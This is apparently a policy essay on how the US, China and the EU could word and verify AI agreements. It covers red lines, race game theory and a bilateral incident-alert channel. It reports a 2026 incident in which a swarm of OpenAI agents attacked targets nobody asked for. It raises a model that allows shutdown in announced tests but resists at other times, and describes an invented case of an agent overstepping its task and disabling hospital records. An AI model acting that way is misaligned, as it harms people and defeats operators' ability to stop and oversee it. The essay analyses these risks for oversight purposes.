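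If the United States and China promised to report "AI safety incidents", an American official might expect to hear about a model that escaped from a test. A Chinese official reading 安全, which means both "safety" and "security", could reasonably include the theft of a model or, since Beijing's idea of national security extends to political stability, a chatbot that spread forbidden political content. Adding the EU would not make the drafting easier, because the German word *Sicherheit* has the same two meanings and EU laws are equally valid in all 24 official languages. The best remedy is to list the events the text covers instead of relying on the general word. Chinese has a separate term for loss of control, 失控 (*shikong*), which leaves less room for confusion.

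The name of the technology causes another problem. American texts now say "super intelligence" because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China has not adopted the term. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson told reporters that Beijing respects the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

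Beijing seems to have found a compromise since then. Trump speaks of "AI" in the ministry's September readout, which Stan quotes, but of 超级智能, "super intelligence", in Yang and Wang's November report, where Xi still uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

Using "SI" for AI in general does no harm in a press report, but researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability in nearly every field. A government that wanted to hide an embarrassing accident could argue that the model involved was capable but not superintelligent, so there had been no "SI incident" to report. The text could prevent this by stating at the start that "SI" in the English version and 人工智能 in the Chinese version refer to the same systems, and then describing those systems by what they can do.

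"Strategic stability" is harder, because the two governments use the same phrase but disagree about what it means. American nuclear strategists use it for a situation in which neither side could gain by striking first. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compared the readouts of the Beijing summit in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*. Liu explains that people in Washington often take the phrase to mean lower risk between rivals. Wang Yi's definition also covers competition within "proper limits" and the three joint communiqués that Beijing cites on Taiwan.

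The American text has moved a little towards the Chinese one. In May the White House wrote of strategic stability based on "fairness and reciprocity", according to Liu. The September fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times has "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang used the added word, "respect", for Beijing's demands about its social system, core interests and right to development, though it probably seemed harmless in Washington.

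In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for this relationship of "strategic stability". If the AI agreements became part of the plan, China could argue that a new limit on chip sales violated its right to development and so undermined the basis for exchanging AI warnings. American negotiators would do better to keep "strategic stability" out of any text on AI. If Beijing insists on the phrase, they could confine it to an opening sentence that creates no duties.

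### The case against vague wording

Critics of broad wording argue that it only postpones disagreement. Governments that agree on "human control" today may discover during an emergency that they meant different things by it, when they have the least time to explain themselves and the most reason to suspect bad faith. Their publics may also believe that the governments have solved a problem they have barely discussed.

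Liu describes the outcome of the Beijing summit as "a mutually useful ambiguity", which let Trump advertise deals and Xi advertise a doctrine. Without some ambiguity, the two governments might not have opened the dialogue. But vague wording that helps start talks can be useless for deciding whether someone has kept a promise.

Negotiators can agree on narrow, practical text even when they share very few values, and this is the better reply to the critics. At their Moscow summit in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed both a broad agreement and a narrow one. In the broad one, the Basic Principles of relations, they promised restraint and rejected attempts to gain "unilateral advantage". Within a few years they were quarrelling over whether Soviet support for one side in Angola's civil war had broken that promise. In the narrow one, the Incidents at Sea Agreement, they promised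 that their navies would not point guns or missile launchers at each other's passing ships. The two navies met regularly to review the agreement, and it outlasted the Soviet Union.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the conduct of ships is a much smaller subject than the conduct of two superpowers. Narrow text also always leaves something out, and a government can follow it to the letter while doing harm it doesn't cover. But sailors can see where a gun is pointing, so the two navies could discuss a complaint without first agreeing on what a superpower was entitled to do in Africa.

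### From a principle to a duty

The same method can make "AI must remain under human control" into something an official could check. The drafters first choose one of the readings, here the ability of operators to stop a model. They then name who must act, what they must do, by when, and what record will show that they did it. A draft might read:

> Each government will ask every developer of a frontier model in its territory to show, before release and every six months afterwards, that its staff can stop within 15 minutes all copies running on computers it owns or rents, using controls the model cannot change. The developer will record the date, the number of copies and the time taken. Each government will tell the other how many developers ran the test and how many passed.

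The 15-minute figure is only an example, and engineers from both countries would have to propose a realistic one. The parties also need to agree on the definition of a frontier model, but they can give different reasons for the test. Brussels could present it as product safety, Washington as national security, and Beijing as both state security and responsible development.

Several of the words address objections from one side or another. "Ask" fits the voluntary American scheme, though the EU and China could make the test compulsory at home. Computers that the developer "owns or rents" include cloud services but exclude copies that other people have downloaded, so China would not have to give up open-weight models. Governments exchange only totals, so no company has to reveal how its controls work.

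The draft does not account for a model that might let its operators stop it in a scheduled test but resist at another time. The developer should therefore run some tests without warning, while the model is doing ordinary work. An added sentence could require this, and the record could show which tests were unannounced.

Before anyone signs, each delegation should ask a translator who has not seen its own version of the text to translate the other side's. If "stop all copies" in its own version appears as "maintain control of AI safety" in the translation, the two governments have not yet agreed on what they must do.

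## Choosing commitments that each side has reason to keep

A government needs a reason to keep even a clearly worded promise. No court can enforce a political commitment, so it will last only while each government expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it.

### Five commitments and what they cost

| Commitment | What a party gives up | How a breach would show | US–China record |
|---|---|---|---|
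| Shared statement | Very little | An official contradicts it, or a secret programme leaks | Nuclear weapons, 2024 |
| Notification of incidents | The chance to hide an embarrassing accident | News of an incident arrives from the press or from spies, with no warning from the government | Agreed in principle, September 2026 |
| Exchange of testing methods | Some knowledge that could help a rival build better models | Vague or outdated answers, or results that nobody can reproduce | Bessent raised best practices in May 2026 and testing methods in November; no known exchange yet |
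| Red line | An AI capability or use it might have wanted | A test, leak or accident reveals a model that has crossed the line | None |
| Limit on development | Speed, revenue and perhaps a lead | A surprisingly strong new model, or heavy use of chips that nobody can explain | None |

Commitments further down the table require each side to give up more, but breaches don't become easier to detect. A limit on development requires the largest sacrifice, yet a company could break it inside a data centre that no foreigner visits. Even a promise to notify the other sides is hard to judge from outside, because a year without warnings could mean that nothing happened or that one government did not report an incident.

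The United States and China could check an exchange of testing methods fairly easily by testing the same open-weight model and comparing their results. If Chinese testers reported that the model could not help with a dangerous task, and American testers got that help within an hour, either the Chinese methods were weak or the Chinese side was holding something back.

Americans disagree about how demanding the commitments should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser degree, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, favor only parallel steps that each government already considers worthwhile. Parallel steps are easier to arrange because neither government can accuse the other of failing to do its share. But a government will take them only if it benefits from its own restraint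 whatever the other side does, and that may not be true of a limit on development.

### A worked example

Suppose two countries must each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers here are invented. If both restrain, each wins a prize of 5, which stands for the wealth and power that AI brings. If both race, each also wins 5, because neither gets ahead. If only one races, it wins 8 and the other wins 2. A catastrophe would cost each country 100, and its probability is 1% if both restrain, 6% if one races and 7% if both race. A country's payoff is its prize minus the expected loss:

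| | The other country restrains | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 5 − 1 = 4 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| **Race** | 8 − 6 = 2 | 5 − 7 = −2 |

Each country should do what it expects the other to do. If the other shows restraint, restraint yields 4 and racing yields 2, but if the other races, racing yields −2 and restraint yields −4. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to chase a hare instead. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but mutual racing is also stable because neither can do better by stopping alone.

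The choice therefore depends on how confident a country is that the other will not cheat. A country that trusts the other loses 2 points if the other cheats (−4 instead of −2) and gains 2 if it does not (4 instead of 2). The confidence it needs is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which here is 2/(2 + 2), or 50%. Inspections can lower that figure. If inspectors caught cheating early enough to cut the loss from 2 points to 0.5, a country would need only 20% confidence.

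The size of the danger matters just as much. Multiplying all three probabilities by the same number, *k*, gives these results:

| *k* | Chance of catastrophe if both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5% | Race, whatever the other country does |
| 1 | 7% | Restrain if at least 50% confident that the other will |
| 2 | 14% | Restrain if at least 12.5% confident |
| 3.5 | 24.5% | Restrain, whatever the other country does |

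Racing is always better when *k* is below 0.6, and restraint is always better when *k* is above 3. When *k* is 0.5, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, although both would prefer mutual restraint (4.5 each) to mutual racing (1.5 each).

One sceptical country can lead both to race. If it believes that *k* is 0.5, it will race. The other may believe that *k* is 2, but once it knows that its rival will race, it does slightly better by racing too (−9 against −10). It therefore makes sense to start with commitments that require smaller sacrifices. Exchanging test results might change the sceptic's estimate of the danger, and a record of honest warnings would give each side some evidence that the other keeps its word.

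Academic papers on AI races disagree mainly about what to include in the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Its formula for a country's security is the country's own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone can only lose. The formula has no term for a catastrophe, on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while misaligned AI is a future one. Some leaders may think this way, but the paper's pessimistic conclusion follows largely from this omission. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assumes that racing is dangerous even for the winner, so it models the race as a stag hunt, with payoffs of 5 for each country if neither races, 3 for a country that races alone and 0 for the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium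 on superintelligence.

The worked example is much simpler than the real choice. Governments choose repeatedly, so a country that catches its rival cheating can resume racing, which makes restraint less risky than it appears here. Countries can also restrain themselves partly instead of completely. On the other hand, private companies do most of the racing, a third country might race while these two hold back, and nobody knows the real probabilities. The United States is also ahead, so its prizes would differ from China's. Finally, the equal prizes for mutual restraint and mutual racing leave out the harm that delay would do, for example to patients waiting for a new medicine.

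### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly endorsed any restraint on AI.

The United States and China could agree to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons because neither had to change its plans. The United States had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in these decisions, and American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to say the same. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the two sides negotiated the timing and context of the announcement but not the policy itself, which each favoured for its own reasons. They think later understandings on AI could follow this pattern.

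In the terms of the worked example, *k* was above 3. A machine that could launch nuclear missiles by itself would put its owner in great danger, even if the rival built one too. The one reason a government might still want such a machine is fear that a surprise attack would kill everyone with the authority to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that reason. But neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have wanted one in 2024, so their statement is poor evidence that they would accept a restraint that meant giving up something they wanted.

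The statement also leaves out most military AI. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the systems that inform that decision. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. An officer today whose AI system had been right a thousand times might be less willing to doubt it. He could pass on a false alarm as real even though he was in control, as the statement requires.

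The text does not cover conventional weapons or AI-driven cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems. Russia and the other nuclear powers are not parties to it. The two governments did not arrange any way to check compliance, so a breach would probably come to light only through a leak or a disaster.

Still, the statement has some value, because an official in either country who opposes automating part of the nuclear command system can now cite their president's words. Obtaining it also required almost nothing of either side.

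### The laboratories' slowdowns

The autumn of 2026 provided better evidence about restraint that requires a sacrifice. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

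The other large laboratories soon agreed, and all four of the biggest had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman wrote that OpenAI would start without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law, which may forbid rivals from agreeing to slow down (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026). He added that pacing did not mean stopping.

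The actual delays have been short. Anthropic at first committed only to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. On the same day, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people, but also said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

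Altman and Amodei think about China much as the worked example would predict. Each will slow down a little on his own, but neither offers to stop while China continues. Altman said that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", ABC News reported, but he also wants Washington's help with international coordination, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事* (2026). Amodei warned in September that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. In December he said he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

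A country with a long lead in AI can accept some restraint, but even small voluntary delays become harder to defend as that lead narrows. In an undated policy paper, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth of a 12-month lead, but nearly a quarter of a six-month one.

Trump puts winning the race first. On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Someone can put winning first without dismissing the danger. If the prize for racing alone in the example rises from 8 to anything above 10, racing is always better, even though the risk of catastrophe stays the same. So an American safety expert might persuade the president that the risk is real and still fail to persuade him to slow down.

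Trump's government does accept voluntary measures. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice-President Vance said the companies' pleas for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

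Chinese state media were even more suspicious. An editorial in Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). A few days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out that the same companies were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. The American commentator Mowshowitz (2026), who wants more caution, similarly complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence while trying to set a good example.

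Beijing has a stronger argument than hypocrisy, because to a Chinese official Amodei's plan looks like an offer to slow down together and stay behind. His essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that makes it permanently second. The example supports their claim, because if mutual restraint gave China a prize of 2 instead of 5, it would get 1 from restraint and 2 from racing alone. It would then race even if it fully trusted the Americans. A deal on pace therefore has to leave China enough to gain, though whether that should include chips is a separate dispute.

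### Red lines

A red line rules out a particular capability, behaviour or use and leaves the rest of AI development alone. Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on five at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. They said that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
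- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada and Andrew Yao from China, all winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Their agreement shows that differences in language and politics need not prevent a shared position on the subject, but none of them could make commitments on behalf of a government.

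The Global Call for AI Red Lines pressed governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with the support of more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. It offered examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves, but left the choice of lines to governments. They have not agreed on any, with less than a month left before the deadline.

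Critics can fairly object that the lines are too vague to enforce. Nobody has defined when a system increases its influence "unduly". It is also hard to decide whether someone has crossed a line. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on their own initiative but did minimal economic damage. If the fourth line applies to harm done, they did not cross it. But its wording suggests that it applies to what a system is able to do, in which case they may have crossed it, and so may other models that have never attacked anyone.

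The Beijing scientists partly addressed the vagueness of red lines by also calling for better tests and for governments to register the most powerful models and training runs. A test can make a vague red line measurable. But a clearly tested limit on capabilities would be hard to accept, because the skills that let a model attack software also let it defend software, and both governments want those skills. A limit on behaviour or use would be easier to accept but would rule out less. Negotiators need to decide which kind of limit they want before they argue about numerical thresholds.

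The best commitment to start with is preventing AI models from helping people make biological weapons. The United States and China have both belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since the 1980s, so neither would give up a weapon it admits to wanting. A country that keeps this commitment also protects itself from some of its own criminals, even if the other country breaks it. Open-weight models would again be the difficult part. A commitment against autonomous self-improvement by AI would probably have to wait, because leading laboratories already use AI to build AI, and a rival that gave this up alone could quickly fall behind.

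### A halt to superintelligence

Some people think that red lines would come too late and that governments should stop the most advanced AI development. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium modelled partly on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is more detailed. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban superintelligence and research leading towards it, and would track AI chips. The draft agreement would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law on frontier models.

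The draft goes further than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would require members to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to prevent superintelligence in countries that never joined, on the grounds that a single breakout anywhere could be fatal. But a country that never joined might see such measures as an attack, and that could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* argues that limited and agreed forms of enforcement are unlikely to raise the risk of military escalation. That is plausible among members, but non-members would not have agreed to the enforcement.

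Another objection is that a halt would delay AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because AI could do great good and because authoritarian states must not build it first. His later support for a verifiable freeze is consistent with this only if he thinks the conditions for one are out of reach for now. Supporters of a halt reply that people could keep today's safe applications, and that superintelligence could still come later, once researchers know how to control it. The reply is reasonable, but the delay could still harm people. If faster progress would have cured a disease five years sooner, patients would go without the cure for those five years.

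A fixed ceiling may also become too high as training methods improve, because developers can get more capability from the same number of operations. A cap that is safe today may not be safe in five years. The draft tries to deal with this by restricting research as well, but counting chips is much easier than finding out what a few mathematicians are working on.

A low ceiling might suit China better than a mutual slowdown, because America's larger stock of chips would matter less if neither country could do giant training runs. China would still have to trust the Americans not to use or secretly improve the stronger models they already have. American leaders would have to give up much of their advantage, and Trump has shown no wish to do that.

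Public opinion is more open to restraint. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an Associated Press-NORC poll which found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast. But people can hold that view without supporting a treaty that would stop their own country's companies, and the people who wrote the draft treaty concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

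A much smaller limit would be a better first experiment. Both governments could ask their developers to adopt a waiting period like Anthropic's before using a new model to improve the next one. A country that kept the promise while its rival cheated would lose about two weeks per model and could then stop waiting. Outsiders would have trouble spotting a breach, so each side would need some access to the other's laboratories or records. Beijing might also prefer a period that a Chinese laboratory had proposed. If the two governments could not agree even on two weeks, there would be little point in negotiating a halt.

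## Setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents

The incident channel is the most practical promise the United States and China have made each other on AI, but they made it before agreeing on what counts as an incident. They still have to decide which events to report, what an alert should contain, who sends and receives alerts and at what hours, and what the receiver must do. They also have to decide how to protect secrets and how to practise using the channel.

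### What is settled and what is open

The American proposal of 20 September for an incident channel left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The US and Chinese presidents agreed to a channel four days later. But in early October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing a notification process that he planned to propose (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*), so the details were probably still open.

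In November Bessent added that either country should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He gave no start date. On 17 November, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel, the threshold for an alert or what should happen after one.

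The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has published two designs meant to fill these gaps. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) proposes a standing body with specialist subgroups that would define terms, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh) proposes a lighter, voluntary line for urgent technical facts. Because Karson Elmgren worked on both, points on which the designs agree shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

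| Decision | What officials have said in public | What the IAPS designs propose |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | "Serious" incidents involving a country's models; no threshold | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Who may send an alert | Either government; no office named | Possibly the US State Department and China's Foreign Ministry, each with a technical agency |
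| Who receives it, and when | Nothing | Officials with technical expertise, faster than existing lines allow |
| What the message contains | Nothing | Technical facts on a shared template, without blame |
| What the receiver must do | Nothing | No enforceable duty; Godek and Elmgren add a joint review afterwards |
| How to protect secrets | Nothing | No exchange of intelligence |
| How to exercise the line | Nothing | Regular messages outside emergencies |

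### What counts as an incident

Karson and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is tampered with or misused, and so endangers life or property on a scale that needs an urgent response. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. An article from Tsinghua CISS suggests organising the wider dialogue around misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. An alert line suits misuse and malfunctions, but systemic risks such as job losses develop over years and belong in ordinary meetings.

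The IAPS definition is sensible but hard to apply in the first hour, when nobody knows how large the response will have to be. Duty officers need triggers they can observe, for example:

- an AI agent has entered computers in another country without permission, and its developer cannot confirm that it has stopped
- someone has stolen the parameters of a frontier model
- an AI system is disrupting hospitals, power, water or payments across a border
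- a developer has good evidence that its model helped someone prepare a biological weapon

Bessent's phrase about each country's own models leaves a gap. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American banks, the developer might not know. Whichever government learns of the danger first should have the duty to warn, wherever the model came from.

Under the IAPS proposal, clearly hostile incidents that a government has attributed to a state would go through other channels. That would keep accusations off the line, but it can take weeks to establish who was behind an attack. According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria a government could misread a technical event as an attack. The channel should therefore exclude an incident only after one government has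 formally blamed the other for it. Until then, either side should be able to use the channel to ask, "Is this yours, and do you know about it?"

### Who sends, who receives and at what hours

Neither the United States nor China has an obvious office to run the channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American bodies with some role in frontier AI, and finds that none is clearly responsible for testing models or for diplomacy. China has a similar problem. Karson and Koh suggest pairing a diplomatic office with a technical one in each country. In Washington, the State Department would lead, with support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already deals with the main developers. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI.

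Bessent's Treasury has led the talks, but it would be poorly suited to receiving alerts at night. The State Department already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which exchanges arms control notices with Moscow around the clock. The centre has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. Karson and Koh suggest copying this arrangement, with a deputy from the AI standards centre.

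The two designs differ on the role of the armed forces. Karson and Koh want civilian hosts because military institutions are more likely to cut contact when relations deteriorate. Godek and Elmgren want both military and civilian subgroups, and would adapt existing defence channels for AI incidents in the physical world, such as a collision involving an autonomous ship. The United States and China seem to prefer separate channels, since their planned memorandum on military crisis communication will be separate from the AI channel. Separate channels make sense provided that the civilian duty officer can reach a military one within minutes, because it may be unclear at first whether a drone has malfunctioned or obeyed an order.

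A line also needs someone authorized to answer it. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. In February 2023, just after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry said Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

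Talks between ministers are a political gesture, so China could refuse them to express anger. A duty officer who acknowledges a technical message isn't making a comparable concession. Both governments should give their officers standing permission to reply without consulting a minister. They would also need to avoid a rule like the one for the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries, which requires 48 hours' notice of a call, according to Karson and Koh. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so a channel staffed only from nine to five in each capital would never be staffed at both ends at once.

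### What the message contains and what the receiver must do

The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 is a useful model for the form of an alert. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters to John F. Kennedy took roughly half a day to reach Washington. The hotline cut this to minutes. It used teleprinters instead of telephones because leaders speaking through interpreters might misunderstand each other or answer too quickly. Each side wrote in its own language, and the receiver translated.

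An AI alert should also begin in writing, on a form that both sides have translated in advance. Karson and Koh point to existing material for a template, including the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents. An invented alert might read:

> This report is urgent and unconfirmed. Since about 02:00 GMT, an AI agent run by an American company has been changing software that hospitals use in at least two countries. The company stopped its own copies at 08:00 GMT and is looking for others. We have no evidence that anyone intended this. We list signs of the agent's activity below. Our engineer is on this line now. We will send the next update at 12:00 GMT.

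The message leaves out the cause, which the sender probably doesn't know yet, and the name of the company, which the receiver doesn't need. It gives a time for the next update so that the receiver won't mistake two hours of silence for deception.

A government that receives an alert should have to do very little, because governments that fear being drawn into a larger obligation may refuse to take part. The receiving government could promise to acknowledge the alert within 15 minutes and put a technical expert on the line within an hour. It should not have to describe damage to its own networks or explain how it will respond.

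During the Six-Day War of 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, off the Egyptian coast. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying there only to investigate. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message on to Egypt, so the warning was useful without the two governments having to agree about the war.

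### Protecting secrets

An alert reveals something about its sender. A Chinese analyst who read twenty American alerts could work out which laboratories have weak security and how capable their unreleased models are. A government could also send a false alert to see how quickly the other side finds a problem and which networks it checks first.

The main remedy is to limit the form to facts that help the receiver protect itself, such as which accounts an agent used. A victim's own technicians could discover many of these facts anyway. The form should have no space for a model's design, its parameters or the instructions that led it to misbehave. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges of this sort, although he warns that distrust could get in the way. To guard against probing, the receiver should send the same short reply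 to every alert, whatever it finds.

The engineers of the 1963 hotline had a similar problem, because encrypted messages could have exposed each country's encryption methods. They used a commercially available machine with random keys on paper tape, which each country delivered through its embassy. This kept the messages private without either side having to reveal a secret technique. The AI channel should also use commercially available equipment, and neither country should connect it to a network that holds other secrets.

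Even with these limits, each government will be tempted to listen for information that gives it an advantage. Brown reported that Bessent said Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. A government that discovered such a leak might prefer to study the data before telling its owner. The channel will be more credible if both sides promise to report such leaks.

### Keeping the line in use

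Operators of the 1963 hotline sent test messages every hour, so they would normally find a broken connection before they needed the line in a crisis. They also had a backup radio route, which mattered because accidents cut the cable several times.

Tests show that the equipment works, but officials also need to know each other. The US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 provides for regular meetings between the two countries' navies and air forces about safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren use it as a model because it has a narrow subject and a regular schedule, and both sides see some value in it. But the agreement did not get anyone to answer the telephone after the Hainan collision in April 2001, and the two sides did not hold a special meeting about the collision until September. Beijing also stopped the regular meetings in 2022 over Taiwan, though they resumed in 2024.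 Regular meetings can make later encounters safer, but a duty officer is still needed to answer calls.

Karson and Koh want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep the line "warm". In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology also argue for a habit of talking before a crisis. Their institute promotes CATALINK, a sturdy global communications system, so it also has an interest in the equipment.

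A reasonable routine would be a daily test message, a monthly call between technical staff and a joint exercise twice a year. In the exercise, each party would receive the same report of a fictional incident outside working hours and record how long it took to find someone who understood it. Because the incident would be fictional, no party would have to reveal a real weakness.

### A worked case: hospitals in Munich and Wuhan

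The invented alert above could come from the following case. A company in California runs an agent that maintains software for business customers. At 6 pm on a Friday in December, the agent enters a medical supplier's update system while trying to finish a task. Its changes lock staff at a hospital in Munich and another in Wuhan out of their patient records. It is 3 am on Saturday in Munich and 10 am in Wuhan. Both hospitals send ambulances elsewhere. Nobody in California notices until midnight, when an engineer stops the agent.

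| Hours after the outage | Deadline or event | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | China's incident rules, if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure (otherwise 4 hours) | The sector's regulator and the police |
| 1.5 | China's rules for passing on a major incident | The Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security |
| 6 | The company discovers what its agent has done | The company |
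| 24 | Early warning under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive | German cybersecurity authorities |
| 30 | California's SB 53, if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| 54 | EU code of practice, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office |
| 126 | EU code of practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office |
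| 366 | SB 53's ordinary deadline | California's Office of Emergency Services |

SB 53 gives companies 24 hours to report an incident in an emergency and 15 days otherwise, counted from when they discover the incident. The EU code allows two days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company learns that its model is involved. China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines. But if a Californian company's AI agent caused a hospital in Wuhan to lose its records, Beijing would learn only about the loss under these measures, not that the agent was responsible.

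None of these reports would reach another country in time to help during the first day, and the rules don't require anyone to warn a foreign government through the new channel. California's emergency office is allowed, but not required, to pass a report to the federal government.

The company might also decide that it did not have to report to California. SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and in the first hours the hospitals may have had delays but no injured patients. Another part of the law covers catastrophic harm, but its threshold is much too high for an early warning. If technicians could restore the records, the disruption might not count as "irreversible", in which case the EU code's two-day deadline would not apply.

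The channel therefore needs its own, shorter deadlines. Each developer could promise to call its government within an hour of suspecting that its system was causing harm abroad, and the government could promise to send an alert within another hour. The American alert would then arrive eight hours after the outage began, too late to prevent the first disruption, but hospitals elsewhere that used the same software could disconnect it. No general US law requires developers to make such a call, but Washington could add this promise to its voluntary testing agreements with them.

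A question from Beijing could speed this up further. Chinese officials might know of the outage within 90 minutes and ask Washington half an hour later whether it knew of a cause. It would be 11 pm on Friday in Washington, but an American duty officer with night-time contacts at the laboratories could start calling them, and the company might find its agent three hours sooner. Without a duty officer, Chinese officials could spend those hours looking at traffic from American computers and wondering whether the United States had attacked a hospital.

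Munich would be worse off because the EU isn't part of the channel. The simplest remedy is for the government sending the alert to copy it to every country it knows is affected. This would not require giving the EU a seat in the dialogue.

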